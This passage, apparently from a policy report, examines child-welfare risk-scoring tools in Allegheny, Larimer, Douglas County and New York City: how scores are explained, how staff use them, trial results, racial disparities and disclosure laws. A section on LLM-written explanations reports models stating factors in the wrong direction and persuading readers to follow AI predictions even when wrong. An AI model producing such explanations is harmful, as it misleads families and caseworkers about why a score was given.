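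A program that treats the two records as independent assigns the full 0.5 to the jail record. One that uses each record to guess the other assigns 0.25 to each, because the treatment record reveals the jail record. The mother could then read that her treatment raised the score, although the model gives it no weight. The second method shows that treatment is acting as a proxy for jail, which an auditor would want to know, but it gives the wrong answer to a parent who asks which records the model counted.

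Two models can also be about equally accurate but rely on different facts, as a LASSO and a single decision tree did in the reoffending study. If a county replaced one with the other, the reasons given for a family's score could change even though nothing in the family's life had. A case explanation describes the model, and most readers will assume it contains more information about the family than it does.

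Version 2 sets a variable to zero when its data are missing, so "no jail record" can mean only that the county found no record. The county also acknowledges that its matching misses some duplicate identities, so a score can leave out records stored under a person's second identity.

Finding the source of a mistake is also hard. The county wrote that many variables differed only slightly but ran on separate scripts, so staff had to correct the same fault in each one. It also found that the original design kept too few intermediate steps for staff to trace a value to its source. A wrong record could raise several lines of an explanation at once, and none of them would show where the error came from.

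The most serious misreading is to mistake a factor's contribution to the score for a cause of risk. The behavioral health record adds 0.5 because, in the old cases, courts removed more children from families that had one. The treatment may have made the baby safer. If the mother stopped treatment to lower her score, the record of her earlier visits would remain, and the baby could be worse off.

### What screeners wanted to see

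The best evidence on explanations in this field comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where the agency was introducing a LASSO model with 461 variables. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes about a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports. In a practice session, three teams reviewed real past cases with their risk scores. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they tended to ignore it. One team said they wished they "knew how we got to the score."

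The researchers designed five displays. One listed each factor in the case with a bar showing its Shapley contribution. Another let screeners change facts and see how the prediction changed. The other three showed, respectively, similar past cases, the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and what had happened to children with each score. Screeners objected that looking at similar cases could bias them or produce self-fulfilling prophecies, and the researchers left that display out of the formal tests.

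Twelve data or social scientists tried the remaining displays first, followed by 13 screeners. Each person read descriptions of seven cases, used the displays and made screening decisions. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and found the list of contributions helpful in 91.8 percent of them, compared with 20.5 percent for the outcomes at each score and 16.4 percent for changing the facts. They never found the list of the model's most important factors overall helpful, which matters for documentation because that list is the easiest for an agency to publish.

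The contributions also confused people, even though the model was a regression. One screener couldn't imagine why two parents' missing birth dates would be listed as protective. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age groups, and one could have a large effect while the other had none. The researchers merged such factors, showed only ten at first, and replaced "true" and "false" with plain statements. In response to Rudin, Zytek and colleagues concluded that understandable factors may matter more than a simple model. An agency can follow both views by requiring a simple model built from understandable factors.

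The 91.8 percent figure measures what screeners said they found helpful, and doesn't prove that the explanations improved screening. The researchers used synthetic family data, with no real outcomes to check against, so they did not measure the quality of the decisions. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the model's development, also co-wrote the paper. The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition. This also suggests some caution, because an explanation that only reassures people who already agree with the score won't help them catch many mistakes.

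The study also found that making explanations clearer could make them less faithful to the model. Screeners wanted information about the case in their own vocabulary and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. "Risk factor" and "protective factor" are more natural terms than positive and negative contributions, but they encourage people to read a missing birth date as something that protects a child. The researchers also warned that people might decide differently depending on whether the risk factors or the protective factors were listed first.

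### Explanations written by language models

Most people find a table of contributions hard to understand, and researchers have started using large language models to turn such tables into prose. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people answered more comprehension questions about credit decisions correctly when they had a written account than when they had only the Shapley values. *Explingo* (2024), a later system from Zytek and others, uses one program to write the account and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

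Understanding an explanation better doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw a written explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not make them more accurate. A language model made both the predictions and the explanations, so the result may not carry over to a separate risk model, but an agency should worry about the same effect on screeners.

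Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in energy forecasting. Written explanations did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised readers' confidence, apparently just because text was present. The readers were language models, so this is weaker evidence about people.

The accounts can also be false. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavorable predictions about loan applicants, employees, students and law school applicants. The explanations correctly stated whether a main factor counted for or against the person 71 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the language model. In 86 percent of the errors, they presented a fact in the person's favor as a reason against them. One model made this error in 37 of 39 cases involving employees with one to five years' experience.

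Because more women than men had that amount of experience, the same model gave the correct direction of the most important factor for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men. Hiding people's sex would not have fixed this, since the errors came from the work records. The two most accurate language models had no such accuracy gaps between groups. But when given applicants' race, one of them gave nonwhite law school applicants less explanation because it used space to assure them that race had played no part.

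Stronger language models are now available, so these error rates may be out of date. Even so, a mother who read that her treatment had raised the score, when it had lowered it, could dispute the wrong record.

Software can catch many such errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the table of contributions and sends any mistakes back for correction. An agency could require this check before anyone reads the text. The check would not detect that another woman's drug treatment had been wrongly recorded in the mother's file, because the table would contain the same mistake.

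## Testing how staff use the scores and what changes for children

Most staff who use risk scores never see a list of what contributed to a score, let alone a written account of that list. Allegheny's screeners get a number or a label, and Colorado's caseworkers get a number and the corresponding chance of removal. If staff can use a score alone well, and fewer children come to harm as a result, an agency might argue that it doesn't need to explain the score.

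### Spotting a wrong score

Staff who aren't given the reasons for a score may try to work them out. Some of the Allegheny screeners Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed did this by rerunning the tool. Suppose a screener adds a grandfather to the report and the score rises from 14 to 17. She learns that something in his records raised the score, but she can't tell whether it was a recent jail stay or a stranger's record linked to him by mistake.

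The fault that affected the AFST for more than two years allowed a more systematic test. It caused errors in some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Screeners were still paying attention to the tool, since their decisions changed once the county introduced it. Chouldechova had earlier written about the AFST with its developers.

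Screeners could notice wrong scores without being given reasons for them because they could check the scores against the caller's account and the family's records. But this was a fairly gentle test, since most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports no evidence that experienced screeners compensated for the errors better than others did, so an agency can't assume that experienced staff will catch them. The study also found that families' exposure to the fault was associated with race.

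The screeners' judgment probably protected some families, but it did not get the fault fixed quickly. A screener can disregard a score that looks too high and move on to the next call. If the screener can also see that the tool has counted six earlier reports when the file contains two, they can report that specific error to the technical staff.

### What caseworkers say when the score appears

Researchers rarely get to hear staff discuss a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decide which reports to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20. It videotaped 52 meetings, and the 41 recordings that were saved properly include discussions of 207 reports. None of the researchers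 had helped develop the tool.

Teams reviewed the family's history, then read the report and reached a view before they looked at the score. When the score matched their view, someone would say that it made sense, and nobody questioned it. Teams found mid-range scores useless. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

When a score differed from their own assessment, caseworkers usually explained it away by arguing that the model relied too much on old records, gave too much weight to certain facts or lacked information about the present situation. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse in which the evidence about a child's cuts was unclear. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and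 the team passed it to colleagues who already had an open report about the child. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The model did not use the current allegation, so one team was doing what the county had asked when it dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the old problems had already been investigated. But caseworkers were wrong to expect parents' criminal records to raise the score, because this model did not use them. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. A list of each factor's contribution to the score would have corrected this mistake, because it would not have included criminal records.

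Eiermann and colleagues recorded these meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. The order of the steps probably mattered too, because a team that has already decided tends to use the score to check its decision. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later removed, but caseworkers discussed only the score. A 20 meant a 35 percent chance of removal in Douglas County, so someone who heard only "20 out of 20" could easily overestimate the danger.

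The recordings came from a larger trial that began in February 2019 and was planned to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children. COVID-19 disrupted the trial. The county also randomized teams each day, so a family reported twice could switch groups.

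Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found similarly small effects in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They used a technical limitation in a large western county, where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They analyzed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report. They concluded that the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other cases to a less intrusive track, mostly in the first months.

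The evidence for that conclusion is weak. After the launch, morning teams accepted 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. The researchers had no reliable record of which earlier meetings took place in the morning, so they could not check whether the two groups already differed before the launch. Their January 2026 draft also describes an increase in investigations of low-risk families in one passage and a decrease in another. Vaithianathan is one of the AFST's developers.

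### A randomized trial with hospital records

The best trial so far suggests that scores can do much for children even if they seldom change a team's mind. *Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes the trial they ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022, which covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Zytek and colleagues also tested their explanation displays in that county.

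A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. Teams of about five caseworkers discussed every report in the usual way. The software then showed them a score for each child in one group, with the household's highest score most prominent, but showed no scores for the control group. Caseworkers knew what kinds of records the model used and that it predicted removal, but they got no reasons for any particular score. They could ignore the scores, and their notes show that they consulted them in at least 73 percent of the cases where scores were available.

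The researchers then counted the children's hospital visits anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the report. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
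| Any injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six figures fell, but none of the drops is statistically significant on its own. For injury visits, the standard error implies a range from about 43 percent fewer to 2 percent more. An index of harm combining all six figures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, children whom the county removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. This result is much clearer, but the researchers had not planned the comparison.

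They had not specified the combined index in advance either. They set out the hospital outcomes in detail in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, in September 2022, after the trial had ended. They wrote that they had only just received the codebooks for the hospital data, which makes it less likely that they chose outcomes to suit the results. Some other checks are reassuring. Children whose scores were temporarily unavailable did about as well as the control group. The overall number of children visiting hospitals did not fall significantly, so families do not seem to have been avoiding doctors.

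The trial's reported results changed between versions of the paper, so it matters which one is cited. *Better Together* reported 29 percent fewer injuries in its January 2025 draft and 21 percent fewer in its February 2026 version. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command. Their corrected estimates still show these gaps shrinking by half or more, but are too imprecise to rule out no change.

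It is harder to explain how the score helped. Teams became better at choosing which families to visit, although they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Based on the teams' written notes, Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved caseworkers the effort of piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what had changed in the family. If that is right, a score can be useful even when nobody follows it. The Douglas County transcripts may then understate the score's influence, because they could easily leave out a question that someone thought to ask, even though they would show a decision that someone reversed.

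Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but they were not fully independent of the people who did. Vaithianathan's research center developed the tool, supplied the scores and managed the randomization. The trial is also part of a research program that she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, which randomized whether supervisors received a score with the ordinary case records. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. For the children at highest predicted risk, the score led to more services and more foster care placements. Access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment. That may mean that children were safer, but some of the drop could have come from the removals themselves, since a child in foster care is no longer at home, where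 a neighbor might notice a problem and report it. The Larimer trial detected no change in removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large one. The Northampton result suggests that a prediction can help bring about a removal, which gives agencies a reason to be careful about who sees a score.

### Comparing Allegheny before and after the AFST

Allegheny introduced the AFST for all its general protective services calls at once, so researchers had to compare different periods. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated it twice for the county. Their first report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), suggested that decisions to investigate had become more accurate, particularly for white children, but that accuracy may have fallen slightly on another measure.

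In the second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016, before the tool, with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, mostly because staff accepted more of the reports that the tool labeled high-risk. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 8 points. Among investigated families, removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 points.

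Removals also fell by 1.5 points after reports of physical and sexual abuse, which staff investigate without using the AFST, so something other than the tool was reducing them. Subtracting this fall from the earlier figure leaves about 1.2 points that the tool might explain. Even that estimate is rough, because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effect from other policy changes the county made over the same years, or from the first year of COVID-19, which fell in the later period.

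In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) avoided the pandemic by ending their study period in September 2019. They measured how often staff screened out a report and a court then removed a child within six months. This rate fell by about three per 1,000 reports for both white children (from 15.0 to 11.7) and Black children (from 30.2 to 27.0). Investigations that led to no removal became slightly less common overall but more common among the highest-scoring families.

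Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how an investigation affects families that keep their children. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey compared children just above the score at which investigation becomes the default with children just below it. These families should be much alike except for the default, so later differences between them are probably due to the investigation. In the two months after the report, children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail, apparently because investigators came across crimes. Supporters of the AFST can fairly cite the lower number of injuries as evidence that a "wrong" flag may still help a child, though a parent's lawyer can point to the jailings to argue that a visit is never just an offer of help.

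### Why studies of racial gaps disagree

The AFST's critics and defenders both cite research on race, and both can cite it accurately, because the studies make different comparisons.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 general protective services reports from 2010 to 2019 to study whether decisions became more equal after the AFST arrived. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Among reports scoring 18 to 20, after adjusting for differences between the reports, the gap fell from 9.2 points to 3.2.

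In its April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a drop in the gap among high-scoring reports from 10.6 points to 1.8, which would be a cut of more than four fifths. The published 2026 article gives a smaller figure of about two thirds. According to the article, the overall gap dropped sharply in the first year and then widened again, while the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

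The article estimates that the gap in removals shrank by 1.7 points, or about half, with an uncertainty range from a 3.5-point reduction to no reduction. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the AFST under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. A journal has now reviewed their work, but no independent team has reproduced it with the same data and method.

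Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, whose analysis the Associated Press reported in 2022, compared screeners' actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. The tool's flags had a larger racial gap, which the screeners reduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the county never meant the tool to work alone, but an agency can still use the comparison to see what it would risk by giving screeners less freedom to disagree with the tool.

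| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before and after the AFST | Gap in investigations fell from 10.9 to 7.6 points |
| Cheng and colleagues | Screeners using the AFST and the AFST alone | Screeners' decisions had the smaller gap |
| ACLU audit | High-risk labels for Black and other households | 33 percent against 20 percent |
| *Better Together* | Low-scoring children with and without the tool | A 60-point gap in investigations largely disappeared |

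The four findings are compatible. The AFST can flag Black families more often than white families while screeners who use it treat the two groups more equally than they did before.

The studies disagree more over what an agency should do. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the default, which makes it harder for a screener to dismiss a high-scoring white family. Cheng and colleagues give a reason to let screeners override it. Grimon and Mills also favor discretion, estimating that requiring teams to investigate high-scoring children would probably have produced worse results than letting the teams choose. Their county had no default, though, so none of these studies has compared the two approaches in the same place.

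A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean that fewer Black families are investigated. In Allegheny, the gap seems to have narrowed largely because staff investigated more high-scoring white families. A councillor who hears that the tool "reduced disparities" should ask for the number of investigations in each group as well as the gap.

The result for low-scoring children in *Better Together* is striking but fragile, because only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black and some comparison groups may have had as few as 23 children. Larger studies of other places have found mixed results. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by about 1 percent after counties adopted a model for use during investigations, mainly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children. Haim and Vaithianathan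 cite research on several counties in one state, where adopting a model was followed by more investigations of poorer families in some counties and smaller disparities in others. These evaluations have examined poverty much less than race, although complaints about poverty are at least as common.

None of these studies can correct for bias in who gets reported, so staff could treat every report equally and still investigate too many Black families.

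### Whether good results can justify an unexplained score

Taken at face value, the Larimer trial's results imply about 34 fewer injury visits per 1,000 children when caseworkers could see a score. If an agency switched off such a tool until it could explain every score, some children might be hurt as a result. This is a strong argument for letting staff use the scores even without explanations.

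The trial is a much weaker argument for keeping the reasons from staff or parents, because it compared a bare score with no score and did not test adding an explanation. An explanation could conceivably do harm. If the benefit came from freeing caseworkers to think about the current allegation, a chart of ten bars describing old records might draw their attention back to the past. An explanation might also help, by showing a team that a high score came from a former partner who no longer sees the children.

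An agency also needs to check that another county uses its score in the same way before relying on that county's results. Larimer's teams discussed each report together, had no default decision and worked in a county that is 92 percent white. The AFST sets a default decision for one screener and a supervisor, in a county where about half the reports involve a Black child. Good results in one county are a reason to test a similar tool elsewhere, and the test should use the rules that local staff will follow.

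### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of these evaluations compared a score with reasons to the same score without them. The obvious design would add a third group to a trial like Larimer's, in which teams saw both the score and its main contributions. The trial would need to be large, because 4,681 children were barely enough to detect the effect of having any score, and the effect of adding reasons is probably smaller. An agency could learn something much sooner by planting wrong records in practice cases and counting how many its staff caught with and without an explanation.

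The outcome data also come from hospitals, courts and agencies, so they don't include a mother's fear after an investigator's visit, or whether she stops telling her doctor about her depression because she worries about who will read the file. A family might accept those harms for a safer child, but nobody has measured them alongside the injuries. The follow-up periods are short too, at most 17 months in Larimer and six months for most of the Allegheny results.

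New York's ACS has ranked investigations since 2018 but says it has not studied how its extra reviews affect the outcomes of cases. It could do so without denying help to the families it considers most at risk. Since it can review only a small share of its investigations, it could compare the cases just above the cutoff with those just below it, as Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey did, to see whether the extra review changed anything for the children.

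## Publishing how the model was built and checked

ACS has audited the model that ranks its investigations, but the public learned the findings only in 2025, about seven years after the model went into use, because The Markup obtained a copy of the audit through a public records request. Allegheny County posts its technical reports online. Officials in both places can truthfully say they disclose their models, so a better test than disclosure alone is whether someone outside the agency could use the documents to catch a mistake.

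A record that passes this test has eleven items, and each one makes a different check possible.

| What the agency publishes | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|
| Purpose: the decision the score supports and who sees it | Whether staff have begun using the score for something else |
| Target: the exact event and period | Whether "harm" in a leaflet means removal, an abuse finding or another report |
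| Data: every variable, its source and the dates of the cases | Whether a record that the agency should have deleted could still count |
| Method: the type of model and how developers tested it | Whether the same families were in the training and test data |
| Weights, and the cutoffs between scores | Whether one family's score is arithmetically correct |
| Error rates by race and income | Which families get the most false alarms |
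| Thresholds | Whether a one-point error would have changed the default |
| Override rules, and how often staff override | Whether staff are really free to disagree with the score |
| Changes between versions | Which rules applied on the day of a particular call |
| Outside reviews, with the reviewers' ties | Whether the reviewers had a stake in the tool |
| A contact for complaints | Whether anyone answers, and how long a correction takes |

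Each item also needs a date, because agencies change their models and rules while the old descriptions stay online.

### What Allegheny published

The county's main record is Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a package of eight documents. It contains methodology reports for the first two versions of the AFST, the ethics review and the county's response, an evaluation of how staff took up the tool, an evaluation of its effects with a summary, and answers to common questions. The county put the cost of developing the first version at $1,185,424, of which $405,424, about a third, paid for the two evaluations. Councillors whose agencies have budgeted for a model but not for evaluating it could use that figure as a guide.

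A lawyer can use some of this without any mathematics. The county explains that Pennsylvania's rules remove unfounded reports from its case system after as little as one year and 120 days, and that the AFST cannot use a deleted report. If a Pittsburgh mother's only earlier report was an unfounded one from four years ago, her lawyer can ask the county to confirm that the report added nothing to her score. The lawyer has grounds to ask because the county published both the deletion rule and the list of variables.

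The package includes facts that reflect badly on the county. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed, screeners began sorting calls by how serious they sounded before running the AFST. A week or two later, some calls in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high-risk scores. The county wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all" and began monitoring how long calls waited. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because the problem was that staff were running the model too late.

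The county also published how often staff investigated reports at each score level. Under version 1, they investigated 61 percent of the reports that the tool flagged for automatic screen-in, 31 percent of those with low scores, and 23 percent of those with no score. A report gets no score when the county holds nothing about the people in it beyond details such as age and address. The figures show that staff screened out some reports the tool had flagged and investigated some it had scored low. An outsider could also ask why families without records were the least likely to be investigated. They may have been safer, or screeners may have taken the lack of records as a good sign.

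Readers can also find contradictions. In one place, the high-risk rule for version 2 covers households with a child "age 16 years or younger," and in another it covers those with a child younger than 16. A household whose only child is 16 would face a default investigation under the first wording but not the second. The label on the screener's display used the second wording, as do the April 2024 rules, but a lawyer with a case from 2019 would need to find out which wording the software applied.

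Two accounts of what call screeners knew about the data behind the score are hard to reconcile. In a February 2017 survey by Hornby Zeller Associates, the consulting firm that studied the tool's introduction, 89 percent of screeners understood what was in the data. Anna Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed screeners who did not know which data went into the score. Both findings may be right, since the county had changed the model in between and some staff had probably left. The survey was also small, with percentages that fit a group of about 18 people. It is worth checking what the survey asked before citing the 89 percent.

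### What is still missing in Allegheny

The most important gap in the version 2 methodology report concerns errors by race. The report gives an AUC of 74.4 percent for Black children and 77.4 percent for other children. It also says that courts later removed flagged Black children about 3.1 times as often as unflagged Black children, and that the ratio for other children was 3.2. The model's developers concluded that it flagged "similarly risky groups."

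Similar ratios can hide very different errors, as these invented figures show:

| | Flagged children later removed | Unflagged children later removed | Ratio | Flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 20% | 3 | 40% |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 3 | 70% |

The developers mention a "slight difference" between Black and other children in the share of flags that proved correct, so the real gap is probably much smaller than this one. They evidently calculated the two shares but left them out of their tables, although including them would have taken only one more row. The tables also have no breakdown by income, although much of the criticism of the AFST concerns poverty.

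The county's offer to supply the weights on request seems genuine, since the ACLU's auditors received them. Posting them for download would still be better, because a lawyer with a hearing next week may not have time to wait for a reply.

The package also doesn't cover the model now in use, because it stops at version 2. The low-risk protocol has changed too. In 2019 it applied to scores of 10 or less when every child was at least 12, and by April 2024 it applied to scores of 12 or less when every child was at least seven. A family with one nine-year-old and a score of 8 therefore had no default in 2019, but in 2024 the default was screen-out. Because the county's current web page has so little information, a reader could easily mistake the detailed 2019 documents for a description of today's tool.

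Some of the reviews from outside the county government were written by people involved in the project. The first methodology report names both ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, as members of the research consortium that won the contract for the project. The county published their analysis in full with its own reply, so readers can judge the arguments for themselves. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of the second Stanford evaluation, describes the research by Rittenhouse and colleagues as one of several "other independent studies," but two of the three researchers built the AFST. Their findings may still be correct, but a councillor who read only the summary would mistake them for independent confirmation.

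Finally, the county gave workers a way to report scores that look wrong, and its answers to common questions describe nothing similar for parents.

### New York's register

New York publishes much less because its law requires much less. Local Law 35 of 2021 requires every city agency to report its algorithmic tools each year. *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, the law's text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, lists what an agency must report: each tool's name, purpose and starting date, the type and source of its data, how staff use the results, and any vendor's role. The law doesn't require error rates, weights, thresholds or test results, so an agency can comply fully while giving outsiders almost nothing to check.

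The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation compiles the reports and asks for somewhat more than the law requires. After public sessions at libraries in Queens in the summer of 2025, it added questions about how much each tool does without staff approval, how often staff use it, and whether a website explains it. The register that took effect in March 2026 covers 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. The table compares the register's entry for the main ACS model with Allegheny's 2019 package.

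| Item | Allegheny, version 2 | Main ACS model, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Screening of hotline reports | Choice of open investigations for extra review |
| Target | Court-ordered removal within two years | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months |
| Data | All 126 variables | Past and current child welfare involvement |
| Method | LASSO, compared with other methods | "Machine learning" |
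| Weights | On request | None |
| Error rates by group | Some figures by race | None |
| Thresholds | Scores and ages | About 3,000 reviews a year, but no cutoff score |
| Override rules | Supervisor must give written reasons | None |
| Changes between versions | Detailed comparison | A few sentences |
| Outside reviews | Ethics review and two evaluations | None |
| Complaints | Feedback function for workers only | Email address at a different city office |

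The entry is strongest on the model's purpose and target, which it describes more precisely than Allegheny's current web page does. But ACS classifies the model under "performance evaluation," presumably because the extra reviews check investigators' work. Someone searching the register's triage and risk management categories for tools that rank families would not find it.

ACS reported six tools for 2025, two more than the year before, and it would be wrong to say that all six score families. One forecasts how many open investigations each borough will have, so that the agency can assign staff. The other five do score children, for different purposes:

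- the main model, which picks investigations for review;
- a model that picks families in prevention services whose planning meetings should get a specialist;
- the model that helps find candidates for housing vouchers;
- a model that finds low-risk families who have been in services for a long time;
- a model that groups service providers by the risk of the families they serve, so that ACS can compare them fairly.

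The model for long-running cases went into use in January 2025 but first appeared in the annual register 14 months later, which makes the register a poor way to alert people to new tools.

### What the audit revealed

According to the audit that The Markup obtained, the main model used 279 variables, including the number and ages of a child's siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of the calls about a child. The model did not use race, but it did use the family's borough, zoning area and community district. The auditors acknowledged that such variables "may act as partial proxies for race."

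In the previous edition of the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's register, from March 2025, ACS described the inputs as administrative data about child welfare involvement, such as investigations and time in foster care. That was accurate as far as it went, since an agency's case files include addresses and health notes, but readers could not have known from it that a family's neighborhood could raise its score.

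ACS could also have published the auditors' admission that most flags were wrong, with a sentence explaining that this is normal when the predicted event is rare. Instead, several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the model from a reporter, who also told them its least favorable statistic.

These findings describe an old version of the model. In 2025, ACS retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022, so the list of variables may be out of date. *The Race to Regulate* (Kring-Schreifels, 2026) still cites the 279 variables and the cases from 2013 and 2014 without mentioning the retraining. It also describes the model as operating in "complete secrecy," although the city had listed it publicly for years.

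Sources disagree even about which cases were used to train the old version. The Markup reports that they were from 2013 and 2014, while the March 2025 register lists investigations closed between April 2014 and April 2016. They may be describing different versions or counting cases differently, and only ACS can say which.

The new entry also shows that ACS changed how it tested the model. ACS trained the old version on investigations closed up to April 2016 and tested it on those closed during the following year. That test was realistic, because a model in use always scores cases that come after its training data. ACS tested the new version on a fifth of the cases from the same years as the training data. This test cannot show how accurate the model remains when practice changes, even though changes in policy and practice were part of the agency's reason for retraining it.

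ACS states that no family appears in both the training and test data for two of its other tools, but it makes no such statement about the main model. ACS may well have separated the families without mentioning it. An auditor should still ask about this before anything else, because such overlap inflated the AFST's first accuracy figures.

ACS says it already checks the model's performance by race. Publishing the results for the new version would answer more of the critics' questions than any other step.

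### The GUARD Act

New York's city council has tried to require more. In 2023, the state comptroller concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. A bill introduced in February 2024 proposed a new office to oversee agencies' algorithms. At a hearing that October, Alex Foard, speaking for the city's technology office, objected that the bill as written might undo work already under way, including staffing for Local Law 35 reports (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity*, 2024). Foard also warned that the new office would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission.

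The council passed a revised version on November 25, 2025, with two related bills. The vote on the main bill was 48 to 0. The three bills form the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act, which City & State (2025) described as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. They are now Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025, according to intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*.

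Local Law 188 establishes an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office is to assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, take public questions and complaints about particular tools, and order corrections. Local Law 193 requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes these standards as covering fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, and states that the Local Law 35 reports are to become part of the office's work. Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

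The complaints procedure and the fairness tests would probably matter most to a family that ACS has ranked. The published list may matter least, because it shows systems without findings and covers only assessments made before deployment. ACS deployed its main model in 2018, so the model could stay off the list indefinitely unless the office treats a retrained model as a new one. The office could still examine it under its general power to analyze tools already in use.

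None of this helps until the office exists. In July, City & State (2026) reported that the city was overdue in creating it and that the decision was now up to a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. At the end of August, McDonough (2026) reported in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations. The council has changed the law, but as of that summer the register was still the main resource a New Yorker could consult. Anyone preparing a complaint would need to check whether the office has opened since then.

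### Reasons for keeping details secret

Local Law 35 forbids agencies from disclosing anything that would endanger the public, interfere with an active investigation or break another law. It does not mention gaming or trade secrets, though an agency might argue that one of these exceptions covers them.

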